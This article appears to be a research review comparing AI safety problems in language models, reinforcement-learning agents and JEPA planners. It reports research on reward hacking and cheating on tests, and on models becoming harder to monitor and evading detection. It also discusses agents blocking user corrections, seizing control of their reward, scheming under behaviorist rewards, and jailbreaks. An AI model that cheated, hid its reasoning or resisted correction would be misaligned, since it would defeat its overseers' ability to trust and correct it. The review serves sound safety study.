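Simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut cheating by 88 per cent without making the models less successful. This defence should carry over well to other kinds of AI, because it changes what a system can reach and doesn't depend on how the system works internally.

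More capable models still cheat. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure reliable.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict what it would do in another. Results may therefore not carry over between settings even for a single model, which is a reason for caution about predictions for entirely new kinds of system.

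### Whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might also start to deceive people or resist oversight. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to pass. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then combined ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system.

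| Training | Effect on misconduct |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with exploitable tests | Rose as the model learned to cheat; final scores of 0.25 to 0.36 |
| The same, with instructions saying that cheating was acceptable here | Stayed close to that of models that never learned to cheat |
| The same as the first, after training on 56,000 documents that presented cheating as acceptable | Rose further; final scores of 0.37 to 0.55 |

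The documents had seemed to work, in that models trained on them spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended that view in debates, but the misconduct still spread. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one training environment, and they note that an outside replication found no measurable benefit from the instructions.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a more limited effect in a relative of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80 per cent of programming tasks. The model scored zero on the main test of malicious behaviour. But it was more likely than a version trained with a stricter grader to pretend it had used tools it lacked, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

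The spread of misconduct from one kind to others may depend on human text. Jose and Stastny suspect that models learn during pretraining to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues found evidence for something similar in GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, which corresponded to a "toxic persona", became more active in models trained to give bad advice, and artificially strengthening it made the original model misbehave. The researchers had trained the sparse autoencoder on pretraining data, which suggests that the model had learned about such characters before it was trained to give bad advice.

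An agent that had never learned from human text would have no such characters to imitate. It could still hack its reward, and Byrnes thinks it would be ruthless for other reasons, but we would have less reason to expect cheating to spread in this way. Telling the agent that cheating was acceptable would also be useless if it didn't understand language.

### Reading networks that are not transformers

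Researchers developed most current interpretability tools for transformers, which can look back at every earlier token in their input. A recurrent network instead keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, which it updates at each new one. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three of these tools on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV.

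Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a similar transformer, and had little effect on flattery in either. Another tool extracts a model's provisional prediction of the next token from its middle layers. It also worked in the recurrent networks.

The third experiment is the most relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly when a question mentioned "Bob". They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activity, on questions that mentioned "Alice" instead. The probe could often recover the right answer to the "Bob" questions even though the model gave the wrong one. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) likewise used existing tools to trace part of how Mamba identifies who receives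 something in a sentence.

These results show that some tools still work on a different network design. But Mamba and RWKV learned from human text, so the experiments don't test Byrnes's claim that the important difference is what a system learns from. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists how recurrent models store and update information as one of the questions that research on transformers hasn't answered.

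Game-playing agents provide a better test. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a bad push can be impossible to undo. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. They found an internal plan that influenced the network's behaviour and predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, and they found that this gave it more time to compute a plan.

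A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains part of how the network plans. Certain parts of the network record the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square. The connections between these parts encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a world model that nobody designed. The network extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. An overseer could therefore read some of this agent's intentions without any written reasoning, though the agent is tiny and its world is a grid that people already understand.

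People can also learn from an agent that has never seen human play. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond human knowledge and illustrated them with example positions. Four top grandmasters got better at solving such positions after studying the examples. This is modest evidence that reasoning learned purely from experience need not be incomprehensible. But the grandmasters had spent their lives studying chess, and nobody would have comparable expertise in an entirely new science developed by an AI.

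Work on LeCun's world models is at an earlier stage. *SparseJEPA* (2025) describes JEPA encodings as "black boxes" and adds a training penalty intended to make them easier to interpret. *LpWM* (2026) found that encodings with mostly zero values also allowed planning with simpler predictors. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) looks for physical structure inside V-JEPA 2. None of these papers studies whether overseers could catch a model doing something harmful.

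### Superhuman players with serious weaknesses

A system can perform excellently on ordinary tasks and still fail against a hostile opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned by playing against itself. Their programs weren't good at Go, but they won more than 97 per cent of games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it unaided.

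Training KataGo against this attack did not remove the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) examined another possible defence, which was to replace the program's network with a transformer designed for images. The new version also became superhuman, but it took longer to train and played worse with the same amount of computation.

Language models have a comparable problem with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its rules. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists these much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its tests included both jailbreaks from earlier rounds and new attacks. The new attacks matter because the Go results show that training against a known attack can leave the cause of the weakness in place. Replacing language models is unlikely to remove this kind of weakness, since it appears both in systems that learned from people and in systems that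 learned only from play.

### Whether written reasoning is becoming less reliable

Thaman found that 72 per cent of cheating episodes came with an explicit justification in the model's chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, described one shortcut as a way to submit something valid in the time available. A monitor reading these justifications would have had a good clue that the model was cheating, but less evidence in the remaining episodes.

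The evidence from newer models is more worrying. OpenAI earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, which is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily hide anything in it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controlled its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and its evidence came largely from these adversarial tests.

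OpenAI's overview doesn't give a cause for the change, so it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning was responsible. The news site Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that lets a network do more of its reasoning internally before writing anything. If so, the cause could be a change in the network's design, its training or both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes a similar decline to faulty rewards, which fits Byrnes's view better.

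Developers may be able to reverse some of the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took three models whose reasoning had become a poor guide to their actions and gave them an extra stage of training. It rewarded a high value of

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where C is the chain of thought, Y is the output and H measures uncertainty. The value is high when reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. The extra training restored most or all of what the models had lost, and it also helped models without the problem.

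When models become harder to monitor, apparent improvements in their behaviour can be difficult to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misconduct might mean a model had learned to avoid detection. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, but the number of flags alone is not enough evidence to conclude that.

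### Results in more than one kind of system

| Finding | Agents trained by reinforcement learning alone | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Yes | Yes |
| Serious weaknesses despite strong ordinary performance | Yes, in Go | Yes, in jailbreaks |
| Researchers can find useful information inside the network | Yes, in Sokoban and chess | Yes, in transformers and recurrent networks |
| Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations | Yes, in CoinRun and other games | Not tested in these experiments |
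| Cheating that spreads to unrelated misconduct | Not tested in these experiments | Yes, in some models |
| Written reasoning that helps reveal misconduct | Does not apply | Yes, but less reliably in Astra |

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how well a method for detecting misconduct in language models works on a JEPA planner or a pure reinforcement-learning agent, though such work may exist. The Sokoban research comes closest, but its agent wasn't misbehaving.

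The most informative experiment would keep the task the same and change how the system learned. For example, researchers could simulate a warehouse where deliveries are checked by a camera that can't distinguish a package from a flat picture of one. They would train an agent from random weights, a language model with reinforcement learning, and a JEPA planner whose goal is the camera's view of a finished delivery. Each system could either deliver the package or fool the camera with a picture.

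The researchers would develop a probe that warns when the language model is about to cheat. They would then follow the same procedure for the other two systems and compare how much cheating each probe caught, with false alarms held at 1 per cent. Similar results would suggest that the method doesn't depend on human text. If the probe worked only on the language model, they could repeat the test on versions with less and less pretraining to see when it failed. They could also let each system keep learning for several weeks and then retry the original probes to test how quickly safety findings go out of date.

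## Proposals for building safety into a system's objectives

In the warehouse experiment, a JEPA planner that showed the camera a picture of a package would be following its objective. LeCun, Silver and Sutton have proposed objectives that should prevent this kind of failure. LeCun would add fixed terms that penalise unsafe plans, while Silver and Sutton would let users keep correcting an agent's rewards. Byrnes has criticised both proposals for largely the same reason.

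### Guardrail objectives

In what LeCun calls objective-driven AI, the planner chooses the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost. Part of the cost is the task objective, which measures how far the final state would be from the goal. The rest comes from guardrail objectives, which the designers fix in advance and which apply whatever the task. LeCun's Harvard slides show the calculation as a diagram. In symbols, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

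C_task(ŝ_H) + Σₜ Σₖ Gₖ(ŝₜ).

Here ŝₜ is the state the world model predicts after t actions, H is the number of actions in the plan, and Gₖ is a guardrail cost. The guardrails apply to every state along the way, so a plan that ends well can still have too high a cost because of what happens in the middle. In a hierarchical planner, they apply at every level. LeCun illustrates hierarchical planning with a trip from New York to Paris, in which a high level chooses the airport and a lower one works out how to hail a taxi.

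Suppose a robot can carry coffee across a room in 20 seconds by squeezing through a crowd, or in 50 seconds by going around it, and its task cost is the time in seconds. If a guardrail adds 100 for brushing past people, the short route has a total cost of 120, so the robot goes around. If the guardrail adds only 20, the total is 40 and the robot goes through the crowd. Designers could prevent such trade-offs by setting a limit on the guardrail cost and discarding every plan that exceeds it.

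LeCun says this would make AI safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". A jailbreak can get around a language model's safety training, but a planner would calculate the guardrail costs of every plan regardless of the request, so a user couldn't disable them with a prompt. This is an advantage when the guardrail measures the right thing. LeCun notes that his scheme is identical to model predictive control, which engineers already use to run industrial plants, and AMI Labs lists industrial process control among its intended applications. A sensor can measure the pressure in a tank, but it is much harder to write a formula for whether a plan would deceive or injure someone.

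### The cost module

LeCun's 2022 paper gives the agent a cost module with two parts, which Byrnes (2023) describes using passages from the paper in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. One part, the intrinsic cost, turns the current or predicted state into a single number that LeCun compares to discomfort. The number might rise when a robot runs low on battery or gets too close to a fire, and fall when the robot stands up, finds something new or sees that people nearby are happy.

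The other part, the critic, learns from experience to predict the intrinsic cost that a situation will lead to later. It works like the value function in reinforcement learning, except that lower values are better. For example, a robot driving away from its charger has no discomfort yet, but a trained critic can predict that it soon will.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that learning cannot cause "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But in his proposal another module, the configurator, can adjust it for different situations. Designers would have to make sure the configurator could not reduce the costs that keep people safe.

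### Searching for a guardrail's mistakes

Even a strict limit works only if the guardrail detects unsafe plans. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 plans a planner considers are unsafe, and the guardrail misses 1 per cent of unsafe plans. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe plan gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Unsafe plans often score better on the planner's objective because they skip precautions, and the planner will choose one that gets through if it scores best among the remaining plans.

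| Unsafe plans considered | Guardrail misses 1% | Guardrail misses 0.1% | Guardrail misses 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If a planner evaluates ten times as many plans, its guardrail needs a tenth of the error rate to keep it equally safe. LeWorldModel's planner already evaluates up to 9,000 plans in its hardest searches, and a more capable system would probably evaluate many more.

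In practice the mistakes would not be independent. A guardrail tends to make the same mistake on similar plans, so 100 unsafe plans may offer far fewer than 100 separate chances of a mistake. But planners also don't choose candidates at random. The cross-entropy method creates new plans by varying the best-scoring ones found so far, so an unsafe plan that scores well and gets past the guardrail will produce more like it in the next round.

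The world model can also be wrong. A guardrail scores predicted states, so a dangerous plan will pass if the world model fails to predict that someone will step into the robot's path. In LeCun's slides, the planner can plan for the worst plausible outcome instead of the average one, which would help if the world model could represent several outcomes. A JEPA is also designed to leave some details out of its encodings, and a guardrail can't take those details into account. The JEPA experiments described earlier don't show how serious these problems are, because they tested progress towards a goal, not guardrails.

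### Aeroplanes, laws and drives

LeCun treats AI safety as an engineering problem, like aviation or car safety. Engineers made airliners safe through decades of testing, backup systems and repairs after accidents, without anyone proving in advance that they would be safe. He also compares guardrails to laws, which restrain people and companies while leaving them free to pursue their own aims. He denies that intelligence by itself produces a drive to dominate.

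The comparison with engineering works well for systems that people can easily stop and repair, because designers learn what to fix when an unsafe plan gets through in a test. But unlike an aeroplane, a sufficiently good planner might anticipate an inspection and hide its faults. Laws rely on most people not wanting to hurt others, and on courts and police about as capable as the people they restrain. Even so, companies regularly find legal ways to do what legislators meant to prevent.

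Byrnes agrees that LeCun's design might lead to a kind and controllable AI, but only if somebody works out what to put in the intrinsic cost. He thinks three of the suggested drives, hunger, pain and curiosity, would make matters worse. For example, a robot that tries to avoid hunger has a reason to take control of its power supply if people might not recharge it. This is instrumental convergence, the idea that power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. A system could therefore seek power without a drive to dominate, which weakens LeCun's argument. Removing the three drives wouldn't be enough, because a goal such as designing a better solar cell also creates reasons to acquire resources. Removing curiosity might also prevent the system from learning.

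LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. He describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In Byrnes's version, people rate frames of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain weighted negatively. The designers then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

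Byrnes says an AI could score almost perfectly by strapping people into beds and giving them endless morphine and heroin, since they would keep praising it and feel no pain. He doesn't predict this exact outcome, but argues that the frozen network and the critic would both have to score situations unlike any in their training, while the planner searched for the ones they wrongly scored as good. In another example, an AI edits films of happy people and finds that certain strange textures score better than any ordinary film. Freezing the network stops the AI from changing it, but also prevents experience from correcting such a mistake.

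These examples refute Byrnes's reconstruction of LeCun's design, but LeCun might have something better in mind. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture that might meet his objections. It also suggests that looking for flaws in LeCun's design is good practice for judging safety proposals written by AI.

The 2022 paper could be defended as setting out a research direction and leaving every component sketchy, but Byrnes thinks motivation deserves different treatment. If biologists proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and offered only a few vague sentences on how to make it care about people, he would want them to stop until they had solved that problem. His argument is less convincing if early versions of the system would be weak enough to correct.

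### User-guided rewards

LeCun wants the basic costs never to change, but Silver and Sutton want the reward to change whenever users dislike the results. They call their proposal one possible approach. A neural network takes in measurements of the world along with the agent's interactions with its user, and outputs the reward:

rₜ = f_φ(mₜ, uₜ)

Here mₜ stands for the measurements (such as heart rate, sleep and steps), uₜ for what the user has said or done, and φ for the network's weights. The network might combine all three measurements if the user asks to get fitter, or return an exam result if the user wants to learn Spanish.

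Silver and Sutton describe this as bi-level optimisation. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise the reward it gets from the current network. At the upper level, the system adjusts φ to make the user more satisfied with what the agent does. They hope this will let a small amount of human feedback direct a large amount of learning.

Suppose a fitness assistant's reward is w × (thousands of steps) + (hours of sleep), and it can recommend either of two routines.

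| Routine | Steps | Sleep | Reward with w = 1 | Reward with w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20,000 | 6 hours | 26 | 8 |
| Moderate | 8,000 | 8 hours | 16 | 8.8 |

With w at 1, the assistant recommends the hard routine. When the user complains of exhaustion, the system lowers w to 0.1 and the assistant switches to the moderate routine, so nobody has to know the right weight in advance.

The paper doesn't explain how to do this in general. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal blog post from August 2026, asks which measurement should take priority when two of them conflict, and how the network should revise what it learned earlier. Neither problem arises when there is only a single weight and one obvious complaint.

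### The benefits and risks that Silver and Sutton list

Silver and Sutton see three safety benefits in learning from experience. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes society, and it can notice when its behaviour upsets people and change course. People can also correct a faulty reward function step by step. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Finally, physical experiments take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. Even if AI helps design a drug, for example, the drug must still be tested in patients.

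Silver and Sutton also warn that people could lose their jobs to automation and that agents that pursue long-term goals could make misuse more dangerous. People would have fewer chances to intervene and might find the agents' reasoning harder to interpret. Silver and Sutton call for further research and compare correcting an agent's reward to the way people revise the goals they set for each other, a process with "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

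Slow physical experiments offer a real benefit for drugs but a limited one for software and mathematics, where an agent can run experiments on a computer. The other two benefits depend on the agent's motives. An agent that can recognise distress could use that ability to avoid causing it or to keep people from expressing it, so the agent would have to get more reward for avoiding it.

### Byrnes's answer

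In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably use reinforcement learning. He then looks for ways an agent could earn a high reward by doing things nobody would want. A fitness agent could force its user to exercise, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. A Spanish-teaching agent with a five-year goal could make copies of itself to earn or steal money, then bribe the examiner.

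Silver discussed the paperclip example on a DeepMind podcast. He suggested that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being could respond to signs of distress, though he said he wasn't claiming to have the answers. Byrnes replies that a reward based on signs of happiness gives the agent a reason to produce those signs by force or by altering people.

He doesn't think the upper level would help. As he understands the proposal, that level might use feedback from a "good" button and a "bad" button to choose the weights on 100 measurements. If every combination of weights leads to dangerous behaviour, even a clever way of choosing among them won't prevent it. He supports the claim that every combination is dangerous with examples, not a proof, and admits he may have misunderstood the design. The claim is false for a weak agent, since the moderate exercise routine is harmless.

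Byrnes accepts that trial and error works for weak agents. Researchers train an agent, see what it does, turn it off if they don't like the result, and change the reward. He expects this to keep producing impressive and profitable systems until an agent can plan well enough to treat being turned off as an obstacle. It would then behave well until its developers could no longer stop it. Failed attempts at deception might give some warning, but he fears that developers would train away the visible signs and consider the problem solved.

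Byrnes may even have overestimated how well trial and error works on current systems. When a reader raised the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 in 2025, he guessed that companies would correct it very soon without any new ideas. A year later, METR found cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that they did not. The problem apparently persisted even though companies had strong reasons to fix it and could turn their models off at any time, so correcting a reward step by step appears to be harder than Silver and Sutton suggest.

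An agent that plans for reward might also interfere with the correction. In the fitness example, the assistant can receive a reward of 26 a day while w is 1, but only 8.8 after the user complains. If it adds up its expected rewards, a complaint lowers the total by 17.2 a day, which gives it a reason to prevent one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes the general problem. When an agent learns its reward function while also trying to maximise it, the human feedback becomes something for the agent to optimise.

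Theorists have proposed changes to the learning objective that remove this incentive in formal models. For instance, the assistant could judge the future by its present reward function, so that it would gain nothing from adopting a more generous one. But it would then have an incentive to keep its present function from changing, which designers would also have to remove.

### Seizing control of the reward

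Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent would have reason to take control of its reward even if the people providing it made no mistakes. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Their argument, which two of them retell in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, runs:

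1. The agent's past rewards fit two explanations. Reward might depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees.
2. Unless the agent starts with a strong bias towards the box, it will consider both plausible.
3. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.
4. The reward then matches the paper, which rules out the box.
5. From then on, the agent tries to ensure that the camera sees a 1 forever. More energy can always make the camera a little safer from accidents, asteroids and people.
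6. If the agent is powerful enough to win a competition for energy, it will leave none for us.

The test is worth running even if the agent is unsure which explanation is right. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent expects to run for 10,000 days, and it gives each explanation a 50 per cent chance. The agent loses at most 0.6 by spending a day on the test. If the camera explanation is right, controlling the camera gains 0.4 on each of the remaining 9,999 days, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 9,999, or about 2,000.

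The last two steps require much stronger assumptions than the test does, namely that the agent can defeat humanity and that it values rewards in the distant future. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per day would value a reward 1,000 days away at less than a twenty-thousandth of the same reward today, so it would gain little from building a fortress to last for centuries. It would also be bad at the long projects that Silver and Sutton have in mind.

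Stating the goal in words may not avoid the ambiguity. In the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said there was no clear way to turn a sentence such as "make the world better" into a program that chooses actions accordingly. Language models weaken this objection, because developers can now use one to grade an agent's behaviour against written instructions. But the agent still receives the grade as a number, and it could try to influence either the grader or the number.

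Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid the problem and have concerns about all of them. The agent could care only about immediate rewards, imitate people or avoid risks. It could also infer people's goals from their behaviour, or choose among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best one (quantilization). Byrnes is sympathetic to some approaches that make an agent focus on the short term, including DeepMind's MONA, but thinks they limit the agent too much to produce AGI.

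Another objection is that reinforcement learning may not create agents that try to maximise reward. A reward can strengthen useful habits without the agent ever thinking about the reward. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* blames the assumption that agents will seek reward for a great deal of wasted safety research, including thousands of hours of its author's own work. The objection is a good one against treating every trained network as Cohen's idealised agent, but it is weaker against Silver and Sutton's proposal, because their agent would plan using a world model that predicts rewards.

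LeCun's planner is somewhat less exposed because it calculates costs from its own predictions of the world instead of waiting for a reward. A plan to cover the camera should look useless if the world model predicts what happens in the real warehouse. In current JEPA planners, however, the goal is an encoding of a camera image, and a picture of a package might match it as well as a real package.

### Rewards that judge only behaviour

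Byrnes thinks both proposals share a deeper fault, which is that they use "behaviorist" reward functions. These depend only on what an agent does and what happens as a result, not on what the agent is thinking. He concludes that such rewards "lead to scheming" in the title of an essay listed in *My AGI safety research*.

Suppose an agent gains 10 points from a lie whether or not anyone notices, and loses 50 if it is caught. If the chance of getting caught is p, the lie is worth 10 − 50p points on average. At p = 0.3 the agent loses 5 points by lying, but at p = 0.1 it gains 5. Punishing detected lies therefore rewards honesty only when p is above 0.2, and below that it rewards concealment. Larger penalties lower this threshold and better detection raises p, but neither discourages a lie that nobody could detect.

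This calculation shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but not what the agent will learn. An agent that learned to be honest before it discovered any safe opportunities to lie might stay honest, because it would rarely try lying and rarely be rewarded for it. Byrnes doubts that an agent that cooperates in the 95 per cent of cases where that benefits it would also cooperate in the other 5 per cent. He points to programmes that tried to teach psychopaths empathy and, by his account, made them better at faking it. That is a loose analogy for a neural network. The outcome probably depends on how much the agent explores, and Silver and Sutton's agents would have years to find cases where cooperating doesn't benefit them.

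The argument also applies less well to LeCun's proposal. His guardrails evaluate a plan before the system acts, using the planner's own prediction of the outcome. If the plan involves a theft that nobody would notice, the world model should still predict the theft, and a guardrail could penalise the plan. But a guardrail trained on human ratings of how scenes look would probably miss the theft, because the people in the scene would seem content.

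Designers could instead make the reward depend partly on the agent's thoughts, using interpretability tools to detect an intention to deceive. Byrnes believes the human brain does something like this, and bases some of his reward designs on it. But training an agent against such a detector may teach it to think in ways the detector doesn't recognise.

### What each side would have to demonstrate

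To test the main objection to his proposal, LeCun would need to build a guardrail against something harder to measure than pressure or distance, such as deceiving a customer, and let the planner consider ten and then a hundred times as many plans. The objection would be much weaker if unsafe actions became no more common, even when independent testers tried to provoke them.

Silver and Sutton would first have to specify their reward network and the rule for updating it. They could then test whether an agent blocks its user's complaints when it has an easy way to do so, blocking them would increase its reward, and nobody seems to be watching. It would be encouraging if the agent left the complaints alone, but a weak agent might do so only because it had not discovered that it could block them. They would have to repeat the test with increasingly capable agents.

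Byrnes's claim about concealment is also testable. Researchers could train agents from random weights in a simulated world where overseers catch only some violations, then compare the agents' behavior when watched and unwatched. If most agents followed the rules even when breaking them would benefit them and go undetected, Byrnes would have to explain why more capable agents should behave differently.

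## Research on the safety of brain-like AI

Byrnes has found flaws in LeCun's guardrails and in Silver and Sutton's user-guided rewards, but he doesn't have a working alternative. He has been looking for one since 2019, when he was writing about AGI safety as a hobby. The Astera Institute has funded his research since August 2022.

### The reward function nobody can write

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which Byrnes published in July 2026, starts with a scenario in which researchers have worked out the cortex's algorithm and used it to build a powerful AGI. The AGI lies and cheats to get reward, and its programmers ask Byrnes what code they should write instead. He assumes other groups are at most a year or two behind, so he has to answer quickly.

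He uses "alignment" to mean giving an AGI whatever motives its designers intended. He leaves open which motives those should be, because he thinks nobody has settled that question either.

Byrnes considers the reward function more important than an AGI's early training, which *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* compares to a childhood. Parents can influence a child who lives with them, but after years in a distant city the grown child may have quite different habits. An AGI that keeps learning would similarly settle into whatever habits suit it in the real world, which programmers can't design. Byrnes therefore suggests mostly ignoring the early training environment. This probably goes too far, because early desires affect which experiences an agent seeks out later, as in his own example of people who avoid addictive drugs.

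Reinforcement-learning researchers have worked much more on maximising rewards than on choosing them. They have a few ideas for how to choose them, such as rewarding curiosity, giving extra rewards for progress, and inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. Byrnes wants a research field that produces dozens more such ideas.

### Setting the desires directly

One of his two plans is to edit what the AGI wants. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) uses "human flourishing" as its example. After the AGI has learned a world model, developers would find the activity in its network that represents human flourishing and change the critic to rate that activity highly. The AGI should then prefer plans that it expects to help people flourish.

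Byrnes argues that the AGI would not make itself believe that people were already flourishing, even if that were easier, because it would judge this option by its present desires. Similarly, someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up would not be content to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon. A reader pointed out that people often do deceive themselves in this way. The developers might also pick the wrong pattern of activity, such as the one for a person saying the words "human flourishing".

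Continual learning causes a more serious problem. If a reward signal keeps updating the AGI's desires, they come to fit that signal too closely, including its mistakes. In an example from *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an AGI rewarded for human feedback kidnaps people to force them to give good feedback. If the developers stop the updates, the desires still depend on concepts that change as the AGI learns. For instance, an AGI that discovered how to copy human minds into computers would have to decide whether deleting a spare copy harmed anyone, and its old concept of flourishing might not cover that case.

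Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable and says he has gone back and forth between them. He now leans towards letting the updates continue, partly because human societies already live with that risk. He is also uneasy about giving an AGI a kind of motivation that no animal has ever had.

### Sympathy and approval

His other plan is to base the reward function on human social instincts. At least a few people turn out wise and kind, so he thinks some combination of innate rewards and experience must be able to produce good motives. He thinks we are doomed whatever we build if people can't bring about a good future, but if they can, sufficiently human-like AGIs should be able to as well. It is hard to know how human-like an AGI would have to be.

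He focuses on two instincts. Sympathy reward, the subject of *Social drives 1*, makes it pleasant to think that someone you like is happy and unpleasant to think they are suffering. If a friend phones to say her medical tests were clear, you feel good because she does, even though she isn't thinking about you.

Approval reward applies when the other person is thinking about you. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) gives the example of cooking dinner for someone called Zoe. If she enjoys it, you feel good, and if she winces, you feel bad. You therefore want her to like you and what you do. Later you may take care over a meal even when she isn't there, because you imagine what she would think. Byrnes believes that pride and the habit of following social norms grow out of this.

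A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that approval can keep a norm going but something else must start it, and that sympathy for a victim can't explain why people punish even harmless offences such as dressing badly. Byrnes called this good pushback and proposed that such patterns begin for non-social reasons.

People also have reversed versions of these instincts, which make them enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights. Byrnes would leave these out by making the AGI treat everyone as a friend. But he worries that an AGI without a major human emotion might empathise badly if empathy depends partly on briefly feeling what another person feels.

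To build all this, programmers would need to know which parts of the AGI's world model represent human emotions. Byrnes leans towards having the AGI watch many videos of people, then using interpretability tools to find and label the concepts. Ordinary face and voice detection software could help the AGI notice people. The AGI would also talk with people and solve problems for them, and the programmers could choose whose approval counted. A detailed model of human emotions would make the labelling much easier, but nobody has one.

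Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AGI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might drug them all. Byrnes raises this objection to LeCun's social drives. He hopes that approval reward would prevent this by making the AGI proud of respecting people's wishes, but the balance between sympathy and approval reward is hard to set. As a crude example, suppose the AGI scores each plan as s × (human pleasure) + (pride in its own conduct), where s is the strength of sympathy. If s is too large, the pleasure from drugging everyone outweighs the lost pride.

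| Plan | Pleasure | Pride | Score with s = 0.1 | Score with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 20 | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Drug everyone | 100 | −30 | −20 | 70 |
| Drug everyone with something far stronger | 1,000 | −30 | 70 | 970 |

With s at 0.1, the AGI gives ordinary help until it invents the stronger drug. Byrnes argues that there must be some strength of sympathy that matters without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know what it is. In this example, a strength that is safe at first becomes unsafe once the AGI has more options. He hopes an AGI that cared about its character would notice its drift towards such plans and object. For that, pride would have to work more like a commitment than a number added to others.

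### Instincts outside human society

In December 2025, Byrnes wrote in *My AGI safety research* that his biggest concern about this plan was that human instincts may have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among others of similar power. An AGI could think far faster than people and eventually have far more power.

The July post argues the point as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks that people who want admiration behave well partly because they might get caught otherwise, whereas a superintelligence with the same desire could brainwash people into adoring it. The optimist answers that some people try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed "pretty sane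 and humble".

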